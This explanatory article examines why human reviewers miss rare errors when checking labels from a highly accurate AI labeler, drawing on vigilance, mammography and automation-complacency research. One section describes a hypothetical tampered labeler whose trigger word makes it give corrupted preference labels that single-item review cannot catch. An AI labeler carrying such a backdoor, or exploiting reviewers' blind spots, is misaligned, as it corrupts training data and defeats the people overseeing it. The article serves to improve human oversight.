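# Why people miss rare errors when they review a highly accurate AI labeler

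## What is a person asked to do when checking an AI's labels?

Most machine-learning models learn from examples with labels, which are judgments such as "this email is spam," "this comment is abusive," or "this answer is better than that one." People once wrote nearly all labels by hand. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write many of them, and people check the results. Psychologists had studied how people watch for rare faults for decades before language models existed, and much of what they learned from radar screens, cockpit displays and X-ray images is relevant to checking labels.

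An AI labeler is a model that assigns labels to data for training or testing another model. A reviewer is a person who sees an item and the AI's label, then accepts or changes the label. Suppose a user has asked a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A recommends cold water and a wool detergent, and answer B recommends bleach, which damages wool. The labeler picks A as the better answer. The reviewer reads the question and both answers, clicks to accept or overturn the pick, and moves on to the next pair. If the labeler is 99% accurate, accepting its pick is correct for 99 of every 100 pairs.

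Real workflows differ mainly in how much of the output a person sees. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of research papers, a model proposed topic tags and the researchers checked every tag against the source text for all 257 papers. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a production system for moderating videos that accepts the model's label outright when the model is highly confident, so no person sees the errors among those labels. Otherwise a person labels the item too, and a second person settles any disagreement. A second model would be cheaper, but the developers found that extra models often return the same label as the first.

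A third arrangement is the spot-check, in which a person reviews a sample. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on AI assistance with public comments about US regulations, one of the researchers reviewed items from eleven labeling steps with the model's label in view and upheld 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided. The paper correctly describes this as "a verification check, not a blind re-annotation". The 95% agreement rate reflects both the model's accuracy and the checker's willingness to accept its labels. Nobody had an independent count of the wrong labels, so we can't tell how many the checker let through.

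A preference label, which marks the better of two answers, can be right even if the chosen answer is incorrect. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chatbots from such comparisons, that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and that both may be correct or both incorrect. Some pairs are so close that choosing either one is not an error. A label counts as wrong only if a careful reader with enough time and knowledge would reject it.

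### From a label to a chatbot

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave the AI labeler instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a text with two candidate responses. They recorded the probability the model gave to "1" and to "2" as its next word, so a label might be 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. Because the order of the responses affected the labels, they ran each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results.

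These labels train a second model, the reward model, which takes a single answer and returns a score. Training adjusts it until the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher than the other. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the chatbot toward answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF; in the older version, RLHF, people pick the preferred answers. If similar labeling mistakes are numerous enough for the reward model to learn from them, they also affect its scores on questions that no reviewer has seen. Lee and colleagues also tried having the labeler score the chatbot's answers directly during training, which leaves no finished set of preference labels to review beforehand.

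Human judges in that study preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those of a baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI labels are also cheaper. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more and an AI label under a cent. He says AI feedback "became the default" after some early debate. In its announcement of a new constitution (a written statement of principles) for its Claude models, Anthropic says that Claude produces some of its own training data, including rankings of possible responses.

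Lambert notes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, and the exact mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. But he estimates that human labels cost at least a hundred times as much as AI labels. That gap alone explains why spot-checks are tempting, since having a person read every pair would bring back much of the cost that the AI labeler had removed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), a statistical paper on measuring how often AI judges agree with people, starts from the resulting constraint that agreement can be observed only on the items a person audits.

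### Keeping score

A reviewer can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong label or objecting to a correct one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the limits of the senses, distinguishes between them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies the theory to people monitoring AI systems. For example, if 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a reviewer who catches 7 of them and objects to 20 correct labels has made 3 errors of the first kind and 20 of the second.

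| | Label is wrong | Label is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 7 (hits) | 20 (false alarms) | 27 |
| Reviewer accepts | 3 (misses) | 970 (correct acceptances) | 973 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain what the reviewer is looking for, is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The reviewer catches 7 of the 10 wrong labels, a hit rate of 70% and a miss rate of 30%, and wrongly objects to 20 of the 990 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Only 7 of the 27 objections are right, about 26%, because 2% of 990 correct labels is more than 70% of 10 wrong ones. If 100 of the 1,000 labels were wrong and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 79% of objections would be right.

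When there are only two possible labels, overturning a correct one makes it wrong. If every objection takes effect, the reviewer in the table removes 7 errors and adds 20, so the data set goes from 10 wrong labels to 23. This is one good reason to send objections to a second person. It is also a good reason to distrust overall accuracy as a measure of review, because someone who accepts every label without reading it scores 99.0%, while the reviewer who catches seven errors scores 97.7%.

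It is also hard to tell from the hit rate alone why a reviewer is missing errors. Suppose each label arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong labels arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap because some correct labels look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread around them, and it measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong labels from correct ones. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects, so it reflects how readily they speak up.

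Both numbers come from the two rates. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, an experiment on mental imagery, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52, and 2% becomes about −2.05. The reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 2.6 and a criterion c of about 0.76. A positive c means the reviewer leans toward accepting the AI's labels.

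If the same reviewer becomes more reluctant to object, with no loss of ability, and false alarms drop from 20 to 2, hits drop from 7 to about 4. If instead c stays where it was and d′ falls to 1.5, as it might if the reviewer stopped reading to the end of each answer, hits drop to about 5 and false alarms climb to about 65. The hit rates are close, but the two reviewers need different help. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives the general rule that a loss of discriminability lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. The reluctant reviewer leaves about 8 wrong labels in the data (6 missed errors and 2 false alarms), fewer than the original 10. When errors are rare, a strict criterion can be sensible, unless a missed error does far more damage than a needless objection.

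Ten wrong labels give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. A reviewer who catches seven of them could have a long-run hit rate anywhere between roughly 35% and 93%. Researchers often plant errors because they can't compute a hit rate without knowing which labels are wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with expert reviewers of an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of only about 1.1. They also didn't reliably act on the errors they noticed, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

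### Time, trust and rarity

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, including trust in the machine, the passage of time and the rarity of errors. Writers on AI oversight often treat these three as one, although each can occur without the others. For example, a page by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, defines automation complacency as poor monitoring of reliable systems, and then combines all three by saying that clinicians may become less vigilant over time when an AI rarely errs, "an effect known as vigilance decrement".

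The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as time on a task grows, and it can occur without AI. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the first major laboratory studies to 1948, when Mackworth had people watch for brief targets. An experimenter could test for it in label review by spreading planted errors of equal difficulty evenly through a session and comparing detection early and late, while keeping the labeler and the error rate the same. A decline could come from lower discriminability, a stricter criterion or both. Distinguishing these requires a fair number of false alarms because, as Skinner and Giesbrecht explain, a false-alarm rate that starts near zero has no room to fall. A quarter of the session in the table would contain far too few cases, with five false alarms and two or three wrong labels.

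Automation complacency means checking a reliable machine less than its errors warrant, and so missing some of them. Automation bias means adopting the machine's answer instead of examining the evidence oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, links complacency to situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The most direct evidence of either would be how long reviewers spend on each pair, whether they scroll to the end of both answers, and whether they look anything up before clicking. A blind comparison also helps. If people choose answer B when they can't see the AI's pick, but accept A when they can see that the AI picked it, they were able to spot the error and the pick kept them from doing so.

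The low-prevalence effect is the rise in the miss rate when targets become rare. It occurs even when people have no machine to trust, and in the first minutes of a task as well as the last. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from visual search experiments. They found that rarity made people much less willing to report a target (a stricter criterion), but did not significantly change their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′). Rarity should therefore reduce both hits and false alarms. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, mixed a rare and a frequent target in the same session. This is one way to rule out a general loss of alertness, because a drowsy observer should miss both kinds. For labels, one might plant many arithmetic slips and few invented quotations, then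 swap the proportions for a second group so that difficulty cannot explain the result.

Trust and rarity are the hardest pair of factors to separate in this job because both depend on the labeler's accuracy. A labeler that is right 99% of the time is wrong 1% of the time, and making it more reliable also makes its errors rarer. Ordinary work logs therefore can't be used to separate the two effects. An experimenter could hold the labels fixed and change only what reviewers believe about their source, telling some that a trainee made them and others that a proven AI did. Any difference between those groups would be due to trust. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, a study of people monitoring displays, notes that the disadvantage of rare targets also grows with time on the task.

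### Honest errors, corrupted labels and triggers

An honest error is a wrong label that nobody intended and that follows no planted rule. Honest errors can still follow a pattern. The labelers that Lee and colleagues tested, especially the smaller ones, tended to favor an answer because of its position, although nobody had designed them to. A corrupted label is a wrong label caused by someone tampering with the labeler. A trigger is a feature of an item that makes the tampered labeler give the corrupted label.

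Suppose a labeler compares pairs of answers for a cooking assistant, and someone has altered it to pick the worse answer whenever the question mentions marmalade. The word "marmalade" is the trigger, and the bad picks on marmalade questions are corrupted labels. On other questions the labeler works as well as ever, with an occasional ordinary error, such as preferring a bread recipe with far too much salt. A reviewer who sees only one pair can't distinguish that error from a corrupted label, such as a preference for a runny marmalade recipe, because both are picks of the worse answer. The pattern shows only across many items, and the trigger is an innocent word that gives the reviewer no reason to object. If the day's batch contains no marmalade questions, it contains no corrupted labels for even a careful reviewer to find.

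## Does error detection fall over a long session?

A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each pair needs more than eight hours to check 1,000 labels. If detection falls over that time, the reviewer is more likely to miss a wrong label near the end of the batch than near the start, even though the AI labeler makes errors at the same rate throughout. Laboratory studies usually find a decline, often within half an hour, while studies of professionals at work have mostly found a smaller decline or none. Label review shares features with both the laboratory tasks and the professional work, so it matters why the results differ.

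### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, reports that these observers were extensively trained and had strong reasons to do well, yet missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

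Mackworth replaced the radar with a simple clock. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle on a plain white surface, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in every 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip. Skips made up 1% of all steps, the same as the error rate of a labeler that is 99% accurate.

Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. Shalev calls the drop drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a drop of about 10 percent and then a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. The half-hour break restored performance completely. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least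 half of it happened in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. One group had a telephone beside them and knew that a message might come. Waiting for it lowered their detection overall, but detection rose sharply when a call after an hour urged them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate credit the interruption rather than the encouragement, because in Mackworth's experiments urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, while telling them how they were performing reduced or removed the decline. Another group watched a second display and learned that an aircraft was entering a danger zone, where they should expect more skips, but this made no difference.

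A wrong label stays on the screen until the reviewer clicks, whereas a skipped step in Mackworth's test was over in a second, so anyone who looked away missed it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent, who helped bring signal detection theory into this field, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline at all when targets remain in view. If he was right, we can infer little about label review from Mackworth's result. But later researchers found that several other features of a task also affect the decline.

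### Pace and memory

One of these is the event rate, the number of things per minute that an observer must inspect, whether or not they are targets. For a label reviewer, every pair of answers is an event. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a faster event rate makes people slower and less accurate and steepens the decline, even when the proportion of targets stays the same. This may be partly because people have less chance to rest. They can relax briefly between events that arrive at regular intervals, and they do worse when irregular timing prevents this.

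Memory demands also affect whether people get worse at telling signals from non-signals. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Raja Parasuraman in which some people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise and could judge each burst on its own. Others heard a series of identical tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder, which required remembering the usual loudness. Parasuraman played either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms both fell over 45 minutes in all four conditions, but d′ (discriminability) fell only when people had to remember the standard and the sounds came fast. His survey of earlier studies pointed to the same combination of memory demands and fast events, defined as at least one every 2.5 seconds.

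Later evidence suggested that this rule was too simple. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 conditions. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the task by a measure of the scatter in the scores. Klein and Feltmate report that the average drop was 0.71 on this scale and that the great majority of conditions showed some loss. The average drop was 0.91 in seven conditions with slow events and no memory demand, compared with 0.72 in the fast, memory-dependent tasks that Parasuraman had singled out.

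The conditions most relevant to labels are those in which people judged letters, digits or words instead of brightness or loudness. When events were fast, the average drop in these conditions was 0.47 if everything needed for the judgment was in view and 0.76 if people had to remember a standard, although the second figure comes from only five conditions. Only four conditions combined symbols with slow events, the combination closest to reading pairs of answers. For symbols with everything in view, See and colleagues' model of the effect of speed predicted almost no drop at the slowest rates and a drop of about 0.5 at the fastest.

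Preference labeling falls between tasks that rely on memory and tasks that don't. Both answers are on the screen, but the instructions for choosing between them may not be. A reviewer may have to remember, for example, that a safe answer should beat a more complete one, and judge each pair by that rule. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) tracked people's eyes during tasks with and without this memory demand. The memory task showed the larger decline only when the researchers imposed a response deadline in their analysis. This suggests that memory demands mainly slow a tired observer, which does less harm when a reviewer can take an extra ten seconds.

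### Why detection falls

Researchers disagree about whether the decrement happens because people lose the ability to see targets, stop looking for them, or become less willing to report them. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still count the cause among the field's central questions after more than 75 years of work.

Some psychologists think that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* groups these ideas as resource depletion, or overload, theories. If they are right, a reviewer becomes less able to follow an argument or check a sum as the session goes on, so d′ should fall.

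Others blame underload, arguing that the job is so monotonous that the reviewer's mind wanders and they respond out of habit. A reviewer who is thinking about something else might click "accept" on a pair of answers without reading them, even though they could still judge the pair correctly if they did.

A third possibility is that people learn how rare targets are. Suppose a reviewer begins the day expecting one label in twenty to be wrong and objects to anything doubtful. After seeing just one clear mistake in a hundred pairs, they object only when they are sure. Their ability to detect errors is the same, but their criterion for objecting has risen. In support of this idea, Klein and Feltmate cite a reanalysis of 30 published studies, which found that participants at first reported too many targets and came closer to the true number over the session.

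| Explanation | d′ | Criterion | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | Falls | Need not change | Fall | Rise |
| Mind-wandering | Appears to fall | Appears to rise | Fall | Fall |
| Changed expectations | Stays the same | Rises | Fall | Fall |

Mind-wandering is hard to measure because it looks like a mixture of lower sensitivity and less willingness to flag errors. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 70% of wrong labels and objects to 2% of correct ones, starts accepting three pairs in ten without reading them but judges the rest exactly as before. The hit rate falls to 49% and the false-alarm rate to 1.4%. Calculated with the usual formulas, d′ falls from 2.6 to about 2.2, and the criterion c rises from 0.76 to about 1.1.

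This ambiguity helps explain why the argument has lasted so long. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock test from Norman Mackworth's, reported a loss of d′. A 1977 review by John Swets mostly supported Broadbent and Gregory. Swets found that the criterion almost always rose with time, while d′ often held steady and dropped by around 20% in the studies where it fell significantly. See and colleagues then shifted opinion back toward a loss of d′.

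Thomson and colleagues later suggested that many of the apparent drops in d′ were artifacts of having too few false alarms. They asked people to watch a stream of words and respond to any four-legged animal. For one group, the other words all named everyday objects, which people rarely mistake for four-legged animals. For a second group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which caused enough false alarms to measure. d′ seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted every word, but when they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, d′ held steady and the criterion rose. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it overlooked much of the older literature.

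*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) separates lapses of attention from two other causes of the decline in detection. A psychometric curve shows how often people report a target as the target becomes easier to see. For labels, it would run from correct picks, through slightly wrong ones, to absurd ones such as recommending bleach for a wool jumper. If reviewers demand more evidence before reporting an error, the whole curve shifts sideways. If they become worse at telling right labels from wrong ones, the curve gets flatter. If their attention lapses, they miss some of even the most obvious errors, and the top of the curve drops below 100%.

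In a visual task with 99 young adults, McCarley and Yamani found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses in the last block than in the first. The loss of sensitivity has held up least well since. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the work online and compared the first four minutes with the last four. They reported decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion, and only "anecdotal" (statistically very weak) evidence of lower sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, ran a preregistered replication, with the plan fixed in advance, and also attributed most of the decline to lapses and the criterion. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a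 commentary on McCarley and Yamani's paper, reached the same conclusion by reanalyzing data from 553 people doing another task.

That is fairly encouraging for label review, because a reviewer who has stopped paying attention or grown reluctant to object still knows enough to catch the error. But lapses in attention let through obvious errors as well as subtle ones, so checking only the pairs that look difficult would not make up for them.

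### A million mammograms

Nearly everyone in the studies above knew they were in an experiment, and nothing bad happened if they missed a target. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical index Medline. Before this study, only four had examined people doing their real jobs.

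Their data came from a trial designed on the assumption that detection falls over a session. In England, two experts separately examine each woman's mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes the trial's plan. Experts read cases in batches of 30 to 50, and both normally work through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, both will be least attentive for the same women. In the trial, the second expert read some batches in reverse order. This did not increase the number of cancers found.

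Many experts read several batches in a row, so the team used the time stamps on their decisions to study longer sessions. The team counted how many women's mammograms each expert had read since last going 20 minutes without entering a decision. The analysis covered 360 experts and 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of these women, and another 2,046 developed symptoms that led to a diagnosis within three years. These later diagnoses reveal cancers that both experts had missed. In total, about 1% of the women had cancer, close to the prevalence in Mackworth's clock test.

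Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in the share of cancers that experts caught as they read through 200 cases. Half of the cases took 36 seconds or less, and 200 cases took most experts more than two hours. The experts recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th, and nearly all of the avoided recalls were false alarms. Average reading time fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. The experts' d′ did not change appreciably and their criterion rose, as the researchers would expect if people search for less time and demand stronger evidence as a session goes on.

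Because the experts chose their own hours, something other than time into the session could have caused the pattern. Recalls fell over the session in whichever order the experts read the batch, so differences between women early and late in the batch are unlikely to explain it. Recalls and reading times also fell when the researchers compared only sessions above a given minimum length. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because the people who chose long sessions were quicker and more reluctant to recall.

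The lack of a significant change doesn't exclude a modest decline, however. Each additional five cases multiplied the estimated odds of finding a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a drop of about 8% in the odds, with a plausible range from about a 21% drop to a 3% rise. The study rules out a collapse in detection, but a loss of one cancer in ten remains possible.

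Radiologists in a Norwegian study flagged fewer cancers later in a session, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analyzed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists, treating 15 minutes without a decision as a break. Between the 10th and the 200th case, correctly flagged cancers fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings, a drop of 10%, and false positives fell from 5.4% to 3.9% of readings. For every 10,000 readings, that is about 4 fewer cancers flagged and about 150 fewer false alarms.

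Backmann and colleagues also estimated the rates needed to calculate d′ and c:

| Cases since last break | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Across 300 cases, the Norwegian radiologists' d′ barely changed, while their c more than doubled. They recognized cancer about as well late in a session as early on, but they needed stronger evidence before flagging a case. The same change appears in the English data, although the drop in detection is easier to see in the Norwegian figures.

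The Norwegian hit rates include only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists flagged, so they leave out any cancer that both missed. Radiologists could also change the reading order, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that some may have put off difficult cases until later. Backmann and colleagues found a cluster of cancers among the first three cases of each batch, probably because the radiologists' coworkers had passed on their suspicions, and left those positions out of the adjusted estimates. They also suggest that a long run of healthy women may itself lower a radiologist's expectation of finding cancer.

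The other field studies are much smaller. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe one with 22 baggage screeners at an international airport, where computers add images of fake weapons to real X-rays. Some screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes, while others could stop whenever they chose, up to an hour. Both groups caught about the same percentage of the fake threats, though the study was too small to detect a small difference. Detection did decline over time when bags arrived at a high rate. Researchers who mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic found no decline among 16 radar operators. A wartime report on radar crews described drops in detection after 30 to 45 minutes but gave few details of how they were measured.

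### Breaks and session length

Mackworth's results made frequent breaks seem an obvious precaution. Klein and Feltmate describe another early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. British guidance has called for breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening, and European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 to 30 minutes of continuous viewing. Backmann and colleagues trace a similar limit for mammography, of 30 to 40 minutes, to European guidelines from 2006, and note that such recommendations rest mainly on expert opinion.

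In the English data, experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of the day's first session and 3.5% by the 200th case. After breaks of 20 minutes or more, the rate started at 4.7% and fell to 3.2%. This suggests that breaks made experts more likely to recall women, which led to more false alarms without a measurable gain in cancers found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases in a row if they wish, with few interruptions and breaks of their own choosing.

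That advice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In England, a false alarm means anxiety and more tests for a healthy woman. In label review, it may only mean that a second person spends a minute checking a good label. If missing an error is much worse than objecting needlessly, a break that makes reviewers more likely to object could be worth taking.

### How far this carries over to labels

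Label review is closer to mammography than to Mackworth's clock in the features that seem to matter most. The item stays on the screen, the reviewer usually decides when to move on, and a pair of answers takes far longer than 2.5 seconds to read. Under those conditions, reviewers will most likely become more willing to accept the AI's labels over a session but lose little of their ability to spot errors.

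If the reviewer in the earlier example became stricter by as much as the radiologists in the Norwegian study did between the 10th and 200th cases, with no change in d′, the hit rate would fall from 70% to about 64%. In a batch of 1,000 labels, false alarms would fall from 20 to about 13. This is only a rough illustration, since none of these studies involved labels, and there are reasons to think that label reviewers would do worse.

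Practice can protect against a decline in detection during a session. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment where people who had practiced a search until it became automatic kept up their performance throughout the session. Experts who read screening mammograms in England get a lot of practice, because they must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. A label reviewer may have little training and may face a cooking question followed by one about tax. Much of label review can't become automatic, because each pair requires fresh reasoning.

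Label reviewers also tend to get less feedback than mammogram readers. English screening centers learn from the cancer registry about many of the cancers they missed, but a label reviewer typically hears nothing about a wrong label that got through. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute experiment in which some participants received regular reports on their performance. Their d′ fell by 0.40 on a standardized scale, compared with 1.09 for people who received none. The task had 900 trials at a little over a second each, so the size of these declines may not carry over to slower work. Still, the result suggests that label reviewers are more prone to decline than the mammogram readers were, because they lack feedback.

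Reviewers may also have less control over their pace than they appear to. A reviewer who must finish 200 pairs an hour has 18 seconds for each on average, even if they choose when to move to the next one. A high quota could hurt detection, which held up at low and medium workloads in the baggage study but declined when the workload was high.

Working faster probably reduces detection more with text than with X-rays. The English experts became 25% quicker over a session with little or no loss of detection, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this is partly because an expert can sometimes sense an abnormality within a quarter of a second of seeing an image. Even so, Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in cancers flagged in Norway. A reviewer can't sense at a glance that the fourth paragraph of an answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine,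 and one who stops after the third will miss the error, however alert they are.

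## Does a reliable machine make people stop checking it?

An alert reviewer may still stop reading early because the labeler has been right a hundred times in a row. Aviation researchers were worrying about this problem, which they called complacency, by the 1980s, when computers were taking over more of the work in cockpits and control rooms and leaving people to watch for failures. Their experiments suggest that people miss many of a reliable machine's failures when they have other work to do, and far fewer when watching the machine is their only task.

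### The automatic engine monitor

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulator on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand to keep a drifting marker in place, managed the fuel, and monitored an automatic system that dealt with engine faults. The system usually caught faults by itself, and participants were supposed to notice and step in when it didn't.

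For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught 14 of every 16 faults) or low (9 of every 16). For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

The researchers also had people do the monitoring without steering or managing fuel. These participants caught nearly all the failures, and the system's reliability made no difference. They had the same gauges and the same machine, so people in the busier condition presumably could recognize a failure but weren't checking often enough.

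The rarity of failures is unlikely to explain the difference between 33% and 82%. The varying system switched between the same two reliability levels that the constant systems used, so its failures were about as common overall. But participants with a constant system could settle into a fixed idea of how much it needed watching, which ten minutes of frequent failures from the varying system would upset.

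The high-reliability system still missed one fault in eight, which would be a poor record for an AI labeler. Other experiments varied reliability directly. In a 1993 experiment by May and colleagues, described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even with the least reliable automation, they caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

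### One failure in a session

A labeler that is 99% accurate makes about one error in 100 pairs, so a reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each pair encounters about one error every 50 minutes. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to that situation, with automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the people who had to steer and manage fuel while monitoring the automation noticed the failure.

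The experiment also had people monitor only the engine system or do a simpler watching task. In the simpler task and in the three-task version, more people noticed a failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who monitored only the engine system did equally well in both periods. It is odd that performance declined in the simpler task but not in the harder engine-only task. One failure also gives only one yes or no per person, so we can tell what share of people caught it, but not whether the others would have missed every failure or just that one.

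Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used an even more reliable system. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether people could catch a single failure over three sessions. Reliability like that of real equipment "severely impaired" their monitoring. Detection was also worse when the displays were more demanding to check, and it declined as people gained experience with the system.

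The effect of experience is worrying for label review, where people may work with the same labeler for months. Practice with a system that nearly always works mostly teaches reviewers that it works, rather than how to find its errors. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind these studies, reports that the decline with experience continued for the highly reliable systems and for the more demanding displays. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

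In Bailey and Scerbo's comparison of reliability levels, the more reliable systems also failed less often, so some of the impairment may come from the low-prevalence effect rather than from what people believed about the system. The comparison of constant and varying reliability mostly avoids this problem.

### An experiment that found no drop in detection

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) expected to find complacency but mostly did not. Forty students monitored a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and a small block of text showed each aircraft's altitude and speed. The students had to report any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, and any altitude reading replaced by three Xs, which meant that the aircraft's equipment had malfunctioned.

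Half the students had a computer aid that alerted them to aircraft at the same altitude. The researchers told them the aid would probably miss a few cases, and programmed it to miss 2 out of 24. One miss came about 15 minutes into the session and the other near the end. The other students saw the same events without the aid, so the researchers could compare how well the two groups caught the cases the aid missed.

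| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the early case | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average time to notice it | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Noticed the late case | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time to notice it | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Overall, students caught 35 of 40 cases with the aid and 36 of 40 without it. These are too few cases to rule out a moderate effect. If we treat the cases as independent, the true detection rate could be as much as 16 percentage points lower with the aid than without it, or 11 points higher. The results still make a collapse like the one in the engine-monitor experiment very unlikely.

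The students' second task may explain why the results differ. The Xs appeared in place of the altitude numbers, so a student looking for Xs was already reading the numbers that would reveal a conflict. In the flight simulator, steering and managing fuel drew people's attention away from the engine gauges. If this is right, extra work interferes most with checking when it draws people's attention away from what they are meant to check.

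### Attention, trust and the first failure

According to Merritt and colleagues, researchers first saw complacency largely as a favorable attitude toward machines, and later as a choice about where to direct attention. In the later view, someone with several tasks gives more attention to those only they can do and less to the one the machine seems to be handling. This can be sensible, especially if the machine is very reliable, but the person notices failures later or not at all.

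Eye-tracking supports part of this account. Merritt and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman in which operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But when Duley and colleagues and Singh and colleagues each moved the automated task to the center of the screen in 1997, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, the complacency remained. People can apparently look straight at a fault and not notice it because they are thinking about something else.

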